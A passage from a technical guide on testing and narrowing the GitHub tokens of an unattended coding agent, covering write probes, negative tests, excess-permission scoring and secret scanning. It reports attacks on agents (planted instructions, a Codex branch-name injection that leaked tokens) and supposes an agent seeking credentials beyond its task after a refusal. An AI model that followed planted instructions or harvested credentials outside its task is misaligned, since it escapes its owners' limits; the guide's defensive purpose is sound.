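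Gato-X uses a similar method to test whether a token can change workflow files. It creates a tree (the object Git uses to record the names and contents of a folder) with an extra file in `.github/workflows`. It never creates a commit from the tree, so no workflow can start. GitHub's documentation doesn't mention needing the workflow permission for this, but the tool's developer found that the request failed without it.

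GitHub hasn't documented this behaviour, so it could change without notice. If GitHub began to accept such trees from every token that can write code, the probe would report workflow permission for tokens that lack it. That false alarm would be better than missing a dangerous token.

### Adding and deleting a reaction

Pull request 4 in the GitHub repository ambient-code/review-roadmap introduces a check that tests write access by adding a reaction, which is an emoji attached to an issue, pull request or comment. The check returns granted, denied or uncertain.

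The third result is what makes this design worth copying. Many checks return only yes or no, so a programmer has to count a timeout as one or the other, and either choice can be wrong. A sensible way to sort the replies would be:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| 201, and the program then deletes the reaction | Granted |
| 403 with "Resource not accessible" | Denied |
| 404, a rate limit, a timeout, a server error, or nothing to react to | Uncertain |

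Adding a reaction is more intrusive than creating an unattached blob, because other people can see the reaction until the program deletes it. It is also weaker evidence that the agent can push code, because it requires access to issues or pull requests, which a token can have without push access. On a public repository, people with no special role can usually react too, so a "granted" result there doesn't mean that the agent can write anything else.

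Deleting the test reaction can remove a thumbs-up that the token's owner had already given the pull request. In that case, GitHub returns 200 and the existing reaction instead of 201 and a new one, so the program should delete the reaction only after a 201.

### A full rehearsal

To find out whether the linter agent can do its whole job, a program can do a small version of that job with the agent's token:

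1. Create a commit that changes no files, with `git commit --allow-empty`.
2. Push it to a new branch, named the way the agent would name one.
3. Open a draft pull request from that branch.
4. Close the pull request.
5. Delete the branch.

A single push of an empty commit to a new branch tests the grant, the repositories covered, the owner's role, the organisation's policy and the rules for new branches. It would have caught the rule about ticket numbers. It can still miss rules that depend on what the agent writes, such as a limit on file size, because the commit is empty.

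The rehearsal also disturbs other people the most. The push and the pull request can start workflows, which cost money and may do more than run tests. Adding `[skip ci]` to the commit message stops workflows that start on an ordinary push or pull request, but not those that start on `pull_request_target`, which run with the main repository's privileges. Before the first rehearsal, someone should read the workflow files to see what a new branch and pull request would trigger. If the agent uses `GITHUB_TOKEN`, its push won't normally trigger workflows, so a rehearsal with a different token would have side effects that the agent's own push wouldn't.

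A draft pull request is marked as not ready for review, but people who watch the repository may still get a notification, and a webhook may post the pull request in the team's chat. A clear title such as "Automatic permission test, please ignore" reduces confusion.

Clean-up is never quite complete, because GitHub doesn't let users delete pull requests. Each rehearsal leaves a closed one behind, so nightly rehearsals would leave 365 a year. The test branch may also remain if the program crashes, the token expires or a rule forbids deleting branches. Giving all test branches the same prefix, where the naming rules allow it, lets the next run find and remove old ones. The program should delete only branches that its log shows it created, in case a colleague has used the same prefix.

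A full rehearsal makes sense when the token, the owner's role or a rule has changed, and a smaller probe is enough on other nights. A team could also make the rehearsal part of the job. The linter agent could push its branch and open its draft pull request in the first minute, then add fixes to that branch as it makes them. If GitHub refuses, the run fails before it has used a night's computing. A successful run leaves only the pull request the owner wanted. The drawback is that the agent needs write access from the start, so the team can't give it a read-only token while it studies the code.

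### Keeping a record of the probes

The team should log every probe, including those that change nothing. Gato-X reports that its tests on issues, pull requests and Actions settings created no events in GitHub's audit log at the time of writing. If something unexpected later appears in the repository, the program's own log may be the only record of what it did.

Each log entry should contain the time, the token's name, the repository, the type of request, the reply and the ID of anything the program created. The program should also log each deletion and whether it worked. The token itself must stay out of the log. It is best to write the entry before sending the request and add the reply afterwards. Otherwise, a program that crashes after sending the request could leave a branch with no record in the log.

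The log also helps a security team. Someone who steals a token would probably start by trying many operations to see which ones work, and a pre-launch check looks much the same. The security team should know when the probes run and from which machine. Otherwise, somebody may revoke the linter agent's token just before the run.

### Tests that GitHub should refuse

A token with too much authority passes every write probe. To catch one, a team needs negative tests, which pass only if the platform rejects the request. The linter agent needs at least three of these tests, in which it tries to push to the main branch, change a workflow file, and write to another repository.

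A refusal counts only if GitHub issued it for the expected reason. An expired token would pass all three tests, because GitHub refuses every request made with it. Each negative test therefore needs to be paired with an action that should succeed with the same token, such as pushing a new branch. If that action fails, the refusals are not evidence that the restrictions work.

A test push to main can also give misleading results. If the local copy is out of date, Git usually declines to send the push and prints `rejected`, which looks like a pass even though GitHub never received the request. If main hasn't changed locally, Git has nothing to send. A pre-push hook may also stop the push, but it offers no real protection because the agent could skip it with `--no-verify`. The test should start from the latest commit on main, add a new one and push with `--no-verify`. This should produce `remote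 rejected`, which Git prints when the server refuses the update.

A program can't rely on the HTTP status code to tell whether a push succeeded. If the token may push to the repository but a rule protects the branch, the server can return 200 and put the refusal inside the reply. The program has to read Git's output or check whether the command failed. Git can also print `remote failure`, which means the server didn't confirm the update, perhaps because the connection broke. The update may still have gone through, so the program should check main's latest commit.

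Each push should also test only one thing. A server can run a script called a pre-receive hook before it changes any branch, and if the hook rejects a push, none of the branches in that push change. Git's own test *test 0002 pre receive declined* pushes to two branches at once on a server whose hook rejects the push, and Git reports both as `remote rejected`. A program that tried main and a new branch together might wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't create branches.

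A refused push does little harm. According to Git's documentation, if the pre-receive hook declines a push, the server deletes the incoming data from disk. A test is dangerous when the push should be refused but succeeds. If the rule on main is missing, or the token's owner is exempt from it, the test puts a commit on the branch the team builds its software from, and even an empty commit may start a deployment.

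### Running the tests on a disposable copy

The tests that push to main and change a workflow file should therefore run in a separate repository that nobody depends on. It should be in the same organisation as the real one, so that the same policies apply, and have the same visibility and main branch name. An administrator has to copy the branch rules, including any exemptions. The test repository should have no secrets, deployments or webhooks, so that a write that wrongly succeeds can't damage anything.

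Someone other than the token's owner should create the copy, and the owner should have the same role in it as in the target. GitHub normally makes the person who creates a repository its administrator, and some branch rules exempt administrators. The linter agent's owner can write to the target but doesn't administer it. If that owner created the copy, a push to main could succeed there even though GitHub would reject it in the target.

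A fine-grained token limited to the target repository doesn't cover its test copy. The owner can create a second token with the same permissions, but testing it won't reveal mistakes in the first. The test is more convincing if the owner adds the copy to the agent's own token during the test, as long as they remove it afterwards. With a GitHub App, a program can request separate installation tokens for the copy and the target, with identical permissions.

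Tests on even a careful copy show how GitHub treats a certain combination of permissions, role and rules, but not whether the target still has those rules when the agent runs. An administrator may have switched off a rule on the real main branch to fix something urgent and forgotten to switch it back on. A program can reduce this risk by comparing the two sets of rules before each run and repeating the tests when they differ. The copy also lacks the target's other branches, which matters for workflow files.

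For the third test, a write to another repository, the team can create a private repository that contains nothing of value, which the token's owner can write to but the agent's token shouldn't cover. The program then tries to create a blob there. GitHub should return 404, and if the token does cover the repository, the only damage is one unattached blob. This is a good way to catch a token mistakenly created for all repositories. It can't rule out that the token covers a single repository it shouldn't, so the program still has to read the list of repositories.

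### Workflow files that already exist on another branch

According to GitHub's documentation, a classic token without the `workflow` scope can still commit a workflow file if another branch has an identical file at the same path. If a program tests such a token by copying `test.yml` from main to a new branch that lacks it, GitHub accepts the push, and the program wrongly reports that the token can change workflows. The test file therefore needs contents that exist nowhere else in the repository, such as a comment with the date and a random number. It should also run only when a person triggers it, in case GitHub accepts the push.

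The exception can also matter outside tests. Suppose a colleague wrote a workflow that deploys the software after every push, then abandoned it on an old branch. An agent without the `workflow` scope could copy that file unchanged to its own branch, and its next push might then start a deployment. An attacker could plant an instruction to do this, and it would look like a request for harmless copying.

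GitHub describes the exception for the `workflow` scope, which fine-grained tokens don't have, so the owner of a fine-grained token shouldn't assume that its workflow permission behaves the same way. The team can test this in the disposable copy by putting a harmless workflow file on one branch, then using the agent's token to push an identical file to another. If GitHub accepts the push, the team should delete old branches whose workflows it no longer wants anyone to run.

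### The linter agent's test sequence

In this example, the linter agent's fine-grained token has write access to contents and pull requests in the target. The third negative test uses a private repository called `no-entry`. All requests in the first table start with `/repos/{owner}/{repo}`. The program can run them every night.

| Step | Repository | Request | Expected reply | Meaning of another reply |
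|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | `GET` the repository itself | 200 | 401: GitHub doesn't accept the token; 404: wrong name or no access |
| 2 | Target | `POST /git/blobs` with a fixed text | 201 | 403: probably no write access to contents |
| 3 | Target | `POST /pulls` with `{}` | 422 | 403: probably no write access to pull requests |
| 4 | Target | `POST /git/trees` with a new workflow file | 403 or 404 | 201: the token may be able to change workflows |
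| 5 | `no-entry` | `POST /git/blobs` with a fixed text | 404 | 201: the token covers too many repositories |

The refusal in step 4 is informative only if step 2 succeeded, because a token without write access to contents can't create any tree. Step 5 requires confirming that `no-entry` still exists under that name, which a separate program can do with another credential.

If the owner had chosen the classic token with the `repo` scope, steps 1 to 4 would probably have returned the same responses, but step 5 would have returned 201 because the owner can write to `no-entry`.

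The second set of tests runs on the disposable copy, after someone has changed the token, the owner's role or the rules. Git reports the result of a push as text, so the table gives Git's message where there is no useful status code.

| Step | Action on the copy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Push an empty commit to a new branch | Git reports a new branch |
| 7 | Open a draft pull request from it | 201 |
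| 8 | Push a new commit to main | `remote rejected` |
| 9 | Push a workflow file with new contents to another new branch | `remote rejected` |
| 10 | Close the pull request | 200 |
| 11 | Delete the branch from step 6 through the API | 204 |

Steps 6 and 7 are the companions to the negative tests in steps 8 and 9. If step 6 fails, the refusals in steps 8 and 9 prove nothing. If step 8 succeeds, the program should stop and tell the owner to check whether the real main branch has the same gap. Somebody can check this by reading the branch's rules, without pushing anything. If step 9 succeeds, the program has one more branch to delete.

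Any reply that isn't in the tables counts as uncertain. The program can repeat the request after a timeout or a rate limit, but it should first check whether the earlier attempt created anything. If it repeats step 7 without checking, it could get a duplicate pull request error and leave open a draft it never recorded.

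## How can credentials that are too broad be detected and flagged?

The negative tests catch only the excess permissions that somebody thought to test for. If the linter agent's token could also delete packages or change team memberships, none of the three tests would reveal it. To find such permissions, a program has to compare everything the token allows with everything the task needs.

### Missing and excess authority

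The comparison has two results. If N is the needed set and A is the effective authority, then:

Missing authority: M = N ∖ A

Excess authority: E = A ∖ N

The sign ∖ means whatever is in the left set but not in the right set. If M contains anything, the agent can't finish its task. If E contains anything, a mistake or a planted instruction can reach further than the task requires. A token can have both problems. For example, one that administers 39 repositories but doesn't cover the target can't be used for the task, yet it exposes those 39 repositories to mistakes and planted instructions.

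A program can subtract one set from the other only if both use the same units. A practical unit is a permission paired with a repository, such as write access to the target repository's contents. If the program compared permissions alone, a token for all 40 of the owner's repositories would look the same as a token for one.

Often the program can read only the grant, which is an upper limit on A. If the grant lacks a permission the task needs, the agent certainly lacks it too. If the grant includes the permission, the owner's role or a branch rule may still block the agent, so the team also needs the write probes. The grant is the better measure of excess authority, even though it may include operations the owner's role forbids today, because that role can change while the token stays the same.

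*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Stowaway, a 2011 tool that measured excess authority in Android apps by comparing the permissions each app requested with those its calls required. It found that a large share of the apps requested more than they needed. A tool can list an app's calls from its code, but an agent's task comes with no such list. The team has to work out which permissions the task needs, and the comparison is only as accurate as their list.

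### Expanding scopes

The program must expand a classic token's scopes before it subtracts anything, using a table of what each scope implies.

TruffleHog, a tool that searches for leaked secrets, has such a table in its code. The version documented by pkg.go.dev (2024) includes these entries:

| Scope | Scopes it implies |
|---|---|
| `repo` | `repo:status`, `repo_deployment`, `public_repo`, `repo:invite`, `security_events` |
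| `admin:org` | `write:org`, `read:org`, `manage_runners:org` |
| `user` | `read:user`, `user:email`, `user:follow` |
| `write:pakages` | `read:packages` |

The last scope is misnamed. It should be `write:packages`, so a program that looked up the correct name would find nothing and report that the token couldn't read packages. The entry for `repo` is also incomplete. According to GitHub, `repo` gives full access to repository webhooks, but the table lists no webhook scope under it. A program relying on the table would therefore report that a token with `repo` lacked webhook access, and would omit that access from the token's excess permissions.

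The table is from July 2024, and TruffleHog's latest release no longer includes the package, so these faults may be gone. They show why a team should check any table it copies against GitHub's current documentation. A short automatic test that every scope GitHub lists has an entry would have caught the misspelling. If a token has a scope that isn't in the table, the program should report that scope's effect as unknown.

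Some scopes can also give access to another credential. GitHub warns that workflow files and codespaces (development machines that GitHub hosts) can expose a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with different scopes. No table of implied scopes can include that token's permissions, because those permissions depend on the repository's settings.

### A rule for flagging excess

Some unneeded permissions matter much more than others. If a token can set commit statuses and the task doesn't require it, a note in the log is enough, but an unattended agent should never have a token that can delete the repository. A workable rule is to block the token if it grants any unneeded permission in the table below, and to warn about any other unneeded permission.

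| Reason to block | Classic token | Fine-grained or installation token |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | `admin:org`, or `repo` if the owner administers a repository | `administration` at write |
| Deletion | `delete_repo`, `delete:packages` | `administration` at write, which includes deletion |
| Secrets and keys | `codespace:secrets`, `admin:public_key` | Write access to Actions, Dependabot or Codespaces secrets, or to the user's SSH keys |
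| Workflow changes | `workflow` | `workflows` at write |
| All repositories | `repo`, `public_repo` | `repository_selection` set to `all` |

Permission to manage keys belongs with permission to manage secrets, because an agent that can register an SSH key on its owner's account can give somebody access that outlasts the token. Access to "all repositories" is a reason to block even if the organisation has only one repository today, because the token will also cover any repository created later.

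As with the write probes, the program should report what it can't determine as unknown. TruffleHog's code has separate values for "No access", "Unknown", "Error" and "Not implemented". If a pre-launch check can't read a token's organisation permissions, it should mark them as unknown instead of reporting that none are excessive.

Applied strictly, the rule blocks every classic token with `repo`, which is usually right. But an agent that contributes to an outside project may have no alternative, and a machine user with access to only one repository is reasonably safe. The team can allow exceptions if each one names the token, gives a reason and expires. StepSecurity's *Apps & PATs* describes exemptions of this kind that last 30 days by default. It also describes an exemption for all of a user's tokens, including any created later. An unattended agent's owner shouldn't have this exemption,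 because it would let a broad replacement token pass without review.

A warning about excess permissions is useful only if someone can act on it. The fine-grained token that lets the linter agent push code also lets it delete a colleague's branch, and the two permissions can't be separated. If the program warned about this every night, the owner would soon stop reading the warnings. It is better to record an unavoidable permission like this once and deal with it through other limits.

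### Counting the linter agent's excess

The linter agent's classic token has only the `repo` scope. GitHub's description of that scope lists 11 kinds of access, from code to an organisation's team memberships. The agent needs only code from this list, so the other ten kinds are excess. It also needs pull requests, which GitHub doesn't list there but includes in "full access".

How much of this access the agent could use depends on the owner's role. If changing statuses requires only write access, but managing collaborators and webhooks requires an administrator, the agent could manage collaborators and webhooks only in the six of the 40 repositories where the owner is an administrator.

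| Kind of access | Repositories where it works | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Pull requests | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Commit statuses | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Deployment statuses | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Collaborators | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Webhooks | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 172 | 2 | 170 |

The token allows 172 combinations of permission and repository, but the task needs only two. The excess is larger than this count shows, because the table leaves out issues and everything outside the repositories. The fine-grained token has only the two combinations the task needs, plus read access to metadata.

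A useful report would put the serious findings first and say what to do about them:

```
BLOCK    covers all repositories the owner can access: 40, task needs 1
BLOCK    owner administers 6 of these repositories
WARN     commit statuses and deployment statuses: not needed
UNKNOWN  owner's role in the organisation
FIX      use a fine-grained token for the target repository
```

Without a suggested fix, an owner who sees "BLOCK" at the end of the day may look for a way to switch the check off.

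### Weighing excess by harm

In the total of 170, an unneeded commit status counts as much as an unneeded collaborator, although a collaborator could do far more damage. Sharma and colleagues propose a measure that weights each kind of excess by the harm it could do. They tested software that allows or refuses an agent's actions on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, not repository tokens. The measure still fits tokens fairly well, because GitHub also allows or refuses each request.

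They call it over-privilege leakage. It starts from a list of actions that the task doesn't need, each with a weight w:

Leakage = (sum of w for the listed actions that are allowed) / (sum of w for all the listed actions)

Reversible actions have a weight of 1 if they affect only the user's own data and 3 if they affect other people. Irreversible actions have a weight of 9 if they affect only the user and 27 if they affect other people or move money. A second measure, under-provision, is the share of required actions that the software refuses, and it keeps software that refuses everything from getting a perfect score.

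The table in the first section's worked example lists eight operations that the linter agent doesn't need. Five could do irreversible harm to others and get a weight of 27 each: writing a workflow file, deleting a colleague's branch, deleting a repository, adding a collaborator or webhook in the six repositories, and adding a collaborator in the other 34. Pushing to main, approving a pull request and pushing to the other repositories get a weight of 3 each. The total is 144.

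The classic token allows four of the eight operations, with a total weight of 60, so its leakage is 60/144, or about 0.42. The fine-grained token allows only two, deleting a colleague's branch and approving a pull request, so its leakage is 30/144, or about 0.21.

These figures depend heavily on judgement. If colleagues always keep copies of their branches, deleting a branch is reversible and the weight of that operation falls to 3. The classic token's leakage is then 0.30 and the fine-grained token's is 0.05. The classic token still has the higher leakage, but the values change too much for a team to set a pass mark, so the measure is more useful for comparing two tokens on the same list of operations.

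In the paper, a list that allowed the right tools with any inputs had a leakage of 0.355, while a list that also fixed the inputs had a leakage of 0.002. A token with the right permissions on every repository resembles the looser list, since it limits what the agent may do but not where.

The paper also found that low leakage didn't predict whether agents could do their work. Two of the five systems tested differed in leakage by less than 0.009, yet the agents completed 87.6% of their tasks with one and 50.5% with the other. A team should therefore report missing and excess authority separately. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels marking which actions were needed, and the rest relied on the researchers' rules.

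### Why excess scopes persist

Review Board's *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs* (2026) shows how the tool's excessive scopes were discovered in May 2026 and why removing them was controversial. Review Board had been asking for `user`, `repo` and `admin:repo_hook`, but the developer who added support for fine-grained tokens concluded that it needed only `repo`. It requested the user's account details to check that the token worked, which doesn't require the `user` scope. It also didn't need `admin:repo_hook`, because it only showed users how to create webhooks themselves. The developer tested a classic token with `repo` alone, and it worked.

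Another developer wanted to keep `admin:repo_hook` because he planned to let Review Board manage webhooks in a later version, and users with narrower tokens would then have to replace them. The first developer answered that nobody had scheduled the feature and that security reviewers were likely to object to permissions the program didn't use. He preferred a GitHub App, which could request more permissions when it needed them.

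Both had a point. Replacing tokens annoys users and generates support requests, and the program had been requesting the webhook scope for about a decade. But during that time, every user's token carried access for a feature that didn't exist. For an unattended agent, a permission that only a planned feature would use should count as excess until the feature is ready.

This dispute looks less important when each scope is expanded into the permissions it grants. Removing `admin:repo_hook` would not have reduced the token's authority, since `repo` already includes webhooks. Removing `user` would have, because that scope allows changes to the owner's profile. A program that compared only scope names would have treated the two as equally important excess scopes.

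### Programs that analyse a token

If the platform doesn't list a token's permissions, an analyser can try to work them out from the token itself. Ayrey describes one in *TruffleHog Now Analyzes Permissions Of API Keys and Passwords*, which anyone can run with the command `trufflehog analyze`. Its developers built it for leaked keys, whose finder may not know who created them. It reports the key's owner, the resources the key can reach and the actions it allows on them.

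TruffleHog reads scopes from headers where the platform provides them. It also tests permissions with requests that don't change anything and with deliberately invalid ones, like some of the write probes in the previous section. At launch it could analyse about 30 types of key, including those for GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, and could detect but not analyse more than 800 others.

The 2024 code lists 25 repository permissions and 14 account permissions for fine-grained GitHub tokens, but no organisation permissions, which these tokens can also have. A team using that version might therefore get a report that looks complete but omits a token's permission to manage the organisation's members.

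GitGuardian's analyser needs roughly 80 calls because GitHub doesn't let it list a fine-grained token's permissions. GitGuardian documents 54 kinds of request, and 25 of them would create or change something if they were valid, such as storing a secret for GitHub Actions or rerunning a job. Permission to write workflow files is one reason to block a token, but the list has no obvious test for it, so a team should test it separately.

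An analyser is most useful when someone first sets up a token or inherits one without records. Running it every night is a poor choice because it tests dozens of permissions unrelated to the task and relies on the platform to refuse each write request. For an installation token, the response GitHub sends with the token is a better source of information about its permissions and requires no extra requests.

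Neither analyser can determine which permissions are excess, because neither has a list of the permissions the agent needs. A program has to subtract that list from the permissions the analyser reports. Results from one repository may also understate the token's access, which can be greater in a repository that the token's owner administers.

### Organisation-wide inventories

A pre-launch check examines the token that somebody gives it, so it can't find a forgotten token on another machine. For that, an organisation needs an inventory of every credential that can reach its repositories. StepSecurity's page on apps and tokens, available to its enterprise customers, collects this information:

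| Credential | What the inventory shows |
|---|---|
| GitHub App | Permissions, all or selected repositories, events it receives, installation date |
| Fine-grained token | Owner, permissions, all or selected repositories, creation and expiry dates, last use |
| Classic token | Owner, scopes, last eight characters, date of authorisation |

The quickest way to use such a list is to filter it for tokens that cover all repositories, have write access and haven't been used for months. Removing them is unlikely to disrupt anyone. The time of last use can also reveal a problem with an agent. If the linter agent runs at 2 a.m. and somebody used its token at noon, the owner should find out why.

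Detection is weakest for classic tokens. For organisations on GitHub's cloud service, StepSecurity collects only the classic tokens that users have authorised through single sign-on. An organisation without single sign-on could therefore have hundreds of broad classic tokens and see none of them.

On self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server, StepSecurity can list classic tokens only with a site administrator's token that has the `site_admin` scope. That scope also allows the token to delete other tokens, and GitHub doesn't offer a read-only version. The inventory therefore requires a credential more dangerous than most of those it lists. StepSecurity recommends using a separate service account and giving the token an expiry date.

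The inventory covers apps and personal access tokens. It doesn't list SSH keys or show which credentials are on the machine where the agent will run. It also doesn't record what task a token is for, unless the owner put that in the token's name.

### Checks of workflow files

If an agent runs in GitHub Actions, a program can examine its permissions before the job starts by reading the workflow file. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that rates projects' security practices, includes a check of this kind. Such tools look for workflows that give `GITHUB_TOKEN` broad write access or don't set its permissions at all. For the linter agent, the file should contain:

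```
permissions:
  contents: write
  pull-requests: write
```

GitHub then sets every permission not on the list to no access, except metadata. If a colleague later adds `actions: write`, an automatic check can flag it in the pull request, before the change affects any run.

However, a general-purpose tool doesn't have a list of the permissions the agent needs. It may warn about `contents: write`, which the linter agent needs, and pass a read permission the agent doesn't need. A team can avoid this by storing the list in a file next to the workflow file and comparing the two.

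The workflow file does not always show how much access the agent has. If it has no `permissions` block, the token's access depends on a default that an administrator can change elsewhere. If the workflow gives the agent a personal token stored as a secret, the file shows only the secret's name, so a classic token with `repo` looks the same as a token that can read one file. The team has to check that token separately.

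### Every credential within reach

An agent isn't limited to the token its owner intended it to use. As Docker points out, a coding agent on a developer's machine runs as that developer, with the developer's file permissions and credentials. Its authority is the union of what all the credentials within reach allow:

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ

Suppose the linter agent has the fine-grained token, but the owner's SSH key is on the same machine and has no passphrase. The agent can then push to all 40 repositories, including changes to workflow files, because SSH keys have no scopes. Checking only the token would not detect this excess access.

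The search should therefore cover at least these places:

| Where | How to look |
|---|---|
| Command-line logins | `gh auth status` for GitHub's command-line program, and any credentials that Git has saved |
| SSH keys | Files in `~/.ssh`, and `ssh-add -l` for keys already loaded into memory |
| Environment variables | `env` |
| Settings and history | `.env` files, `~/.aws`, the shell's history, MCP settings and the agent's own settings |
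| The repository | `git remote -v` for tokens inside addresses, plus old commits and other branches |

The program has to search from the agent's own account and environment, because a scheduled job may have different environment variables from the owner's terminal, and a container may hide some files and expose others. Protecting a secret from one of the agent's tools may not protect it from the others. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code could read a workflow's environment variables through a system file. Anthropic has since blocked this access.

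The program should record the type and location of each credential it finds, but never the value, because the agent may be able to read the log. It can then analyse GitHub and GitLab tokens in the usual way. The linter agent doesn't need a database password or a cloud key, so the program can flag those without working out what access they grant.

AI tools have added places to check for exposed credentials. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 of these tools and found that many store their logins unencrypted at predictable locations in the user's home directory. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked. Radware's *The New .env* reports keys in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. An agent reads these files at the start of every session, so it receives any keys in them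 without searching.

Data from an attack gives some idea of how many secrets a search might find. Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through software packages, collected secrets from the machines it infected. GitGuardian analysed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, or nearly five per machine. These secrets appeared 294,842 times, or about nine times each. The machines aren't a representative sample, but the number of copies suggests that deleting one file may not remove a secret.

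### Secrets in agents' settings files

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file that Claude Code creates. When the agent asks to run a command and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save the exact command in this file, including any token it contains. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a user approving a request to GitLab's API with the access token written out in the command.

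According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file in public GitHub repositories. About 1% of them (1,122) contained at least one real secret. Apiiro counted 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or the package registry npm. A wider search that included older versions of the file, shared settings and saved chats brought the total to 2,539. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

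TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an earlier count by another company, Lakera, which found the same file in 428 published software packages. Of those files, 33 (nearly 8%) contained credentials. That share is much higher than in Apiiro's study, but Lakera's collection was different and far smaller.

Both studies cover files that people published by accident. For a pre-launch check, it doesn't matter whether the file is public, because an agent can read the copy on its own machine. Nobody knows how often those private copies contain secrets. Claude Code will also run the saved command again without asking, so an agent that has been given a narrow new token could still use the broad old one by repeating a command that somebody approved months ago.

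Ordinary secret scanners missed many of the files. Of the 1,122 files that contained a secret, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Running both would have caught about 81% of the files, compared with 57% for TruffleHog alone. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that scanners look for known formats, such as the prefix of a GitHub token or a long random string. A password typed into a command can look like any other word.

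Scanners can recognise repository tokens more easily than passwords because tokens usually have a fixed prefix. To find passwords, a program can search the settings file for the text that comes before them, such as `PGPASSWORD=` or `sshpass -p`. It is safest for a person to read the list of approved commands before the agent's first unattended run and delete any that contain a secret. The owner should then replace that secret, since copies may remain elsewhere.

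Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program tells Git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have added the published copies themselves. Apiiro pointed out that this protection is in the developer's personal Git settings and isn't shared with the project. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

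### Would an agent find them?

An agent with a narrow task might never look at these files. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* describes GitGuardian's test of how easily an agent finds secrets when it does look. The researchers hid nine credentials in the configuration files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. They then gave the repository to an agent built with ARTEX, a framework for testing computer systems by attacking them. This version had no special tool for finding secrets.

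The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when asked only to assess the repository's security. It used `git` and `grep`, an ordinary text search program, and recovered an AWS key that a developer had committed and then removed in the next commit. The agent refused to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show what it could have done with them.

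This is weak evidence about a linter agent, because looking for exposed secrets is a normal part of a security assessment and the secrets were in a repository, not spread across a developer's machine. GitGuardian also sells tools that find secrets. But the test does show that an agent can find secrets using only the commands every coding agent has. If an attacker plants an instruction to look for credentials, or the agent goes looking after GitHub refuses a request, it will probably find most of what is there. The team should therefore search the target repository's whole history and all its branches for credentials before giving the agent a copy.

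GitGuardian sells a scanner for developers' machines that covers agents' prompt histories, tool logs and settings. The company says it can process 500,000 files in under three minutes (Help Net Security, *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints*, 2026), which would be quick enough to run before every launch. The product can also place honeytokens, which are fake credentials that raise an alarm when used. If the linter agent tried one during the night, the owner would learn that it had sought access outside its task.

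A file scan won't find every credential. Some exist only in memory, and a logged-in program may fetch a new token on request without storing it anywhere the scanner looks. The pre-launch report should therefore list the places the scanner searched, so that readers don't take "none found" to mean that the agent has no other access.

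## How can an agent be held to less than its token allows?

The linter agent's fine-grained token is about as narrow as GitHub allows for the job, but it can still delete a colleague's branch, publish a release and read every public repository. Such tokens may also be able to open issues in public repositories. The owner can't restrict the token's write access to the source code folder either.

Other platforms allow narrower tokens. According to *Branch Protection* from code.storage, a Git hosting service, each token contains its own list of rules about which branches and tags it may change. A team can therefore give an agent a restricted token and a developer an unrestricted one for the same repository.

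On GitHub, a team has to set these limits outside the token. It can issue a new token for each run, set branch rules, put another program between the agent and GitHub, or give the agent read-only access and have a separate job make the changes.

### Issuing a token for each run

A program can request an installation token for a single run and revoke it when the run ends. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this automatically if the team supplies a GitHub App. GitHub's *Authentication* explains that the token gets the permissions listed in the workflow file and the workflow revokes it even if the run fails. The token covers only the current repository unless the team lists others.

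A team can also use different tokens for different operations. GitHub notes that posting a comment requires write access to issues, while opening a pull request requires write access to contents and pull requests. If the step that posts comments has its own token, limited to issues, a mistake in that step can't change any code.

A token that ends up in a log is useless once the workflow has revoked it. But during the run, the token is as powerful as any other with the same permissions, so the linter agent could still delete a colleague's branch. The team also has to create the app and protect its private key.

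If a workflow sets `ignore-if-missing: true` and the app's secrets are unavailable, Agentic Workflows falls back to a personal token stored as `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN`, or to `GITHUB_TOKEN` if there isn't one. It would be better for the run to fail, because someone who deletes the app's key by accident could otherwise switch an unattended agent, unnoticed, to a broader token that lasts for months.

An attacker can also steal a short-lived token while it still works. The security company BeyondTrust found a flaw that allowed this in the version of Codex that runs in containers on OpenAI's servers. SC Media reports that an attacker could put a command in a branch name. If somebody then mentioned `@codex` in a comment or pull request on that branch, Codex created a container to review the code, and the command could send the container's installation token to the attacker. The flaw was in the software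 around the model, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft.

According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, OpenAI released a first fix in December 2025 and limited Codex's access to GitHub tokens on January 30, 2026.

### Branch rules and reviews

The rule on the linter repository's main branch protects only that branch, and few teams write one for a colleague's unfinished work.

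The team could add a rule that stops everyone except developers from changing or deleting branches whose names don't start with `linter/`. GitHub applies the rule by account, so if the agent uses the owner's personal token, the exemption for developers covers the agent too. The rule restricts the agent only if the agent has its own identity, through a GitHub App or a machine user.

Administrators can let certain roles, teams and apps bypass a rule. Suppose the team already has an app that publishes releases and is allowed to push to main. If the linter agent uses the same app, it can push to main too. The agent should therefore have its own app, and somebody should read the bypass list as well as test the rule.

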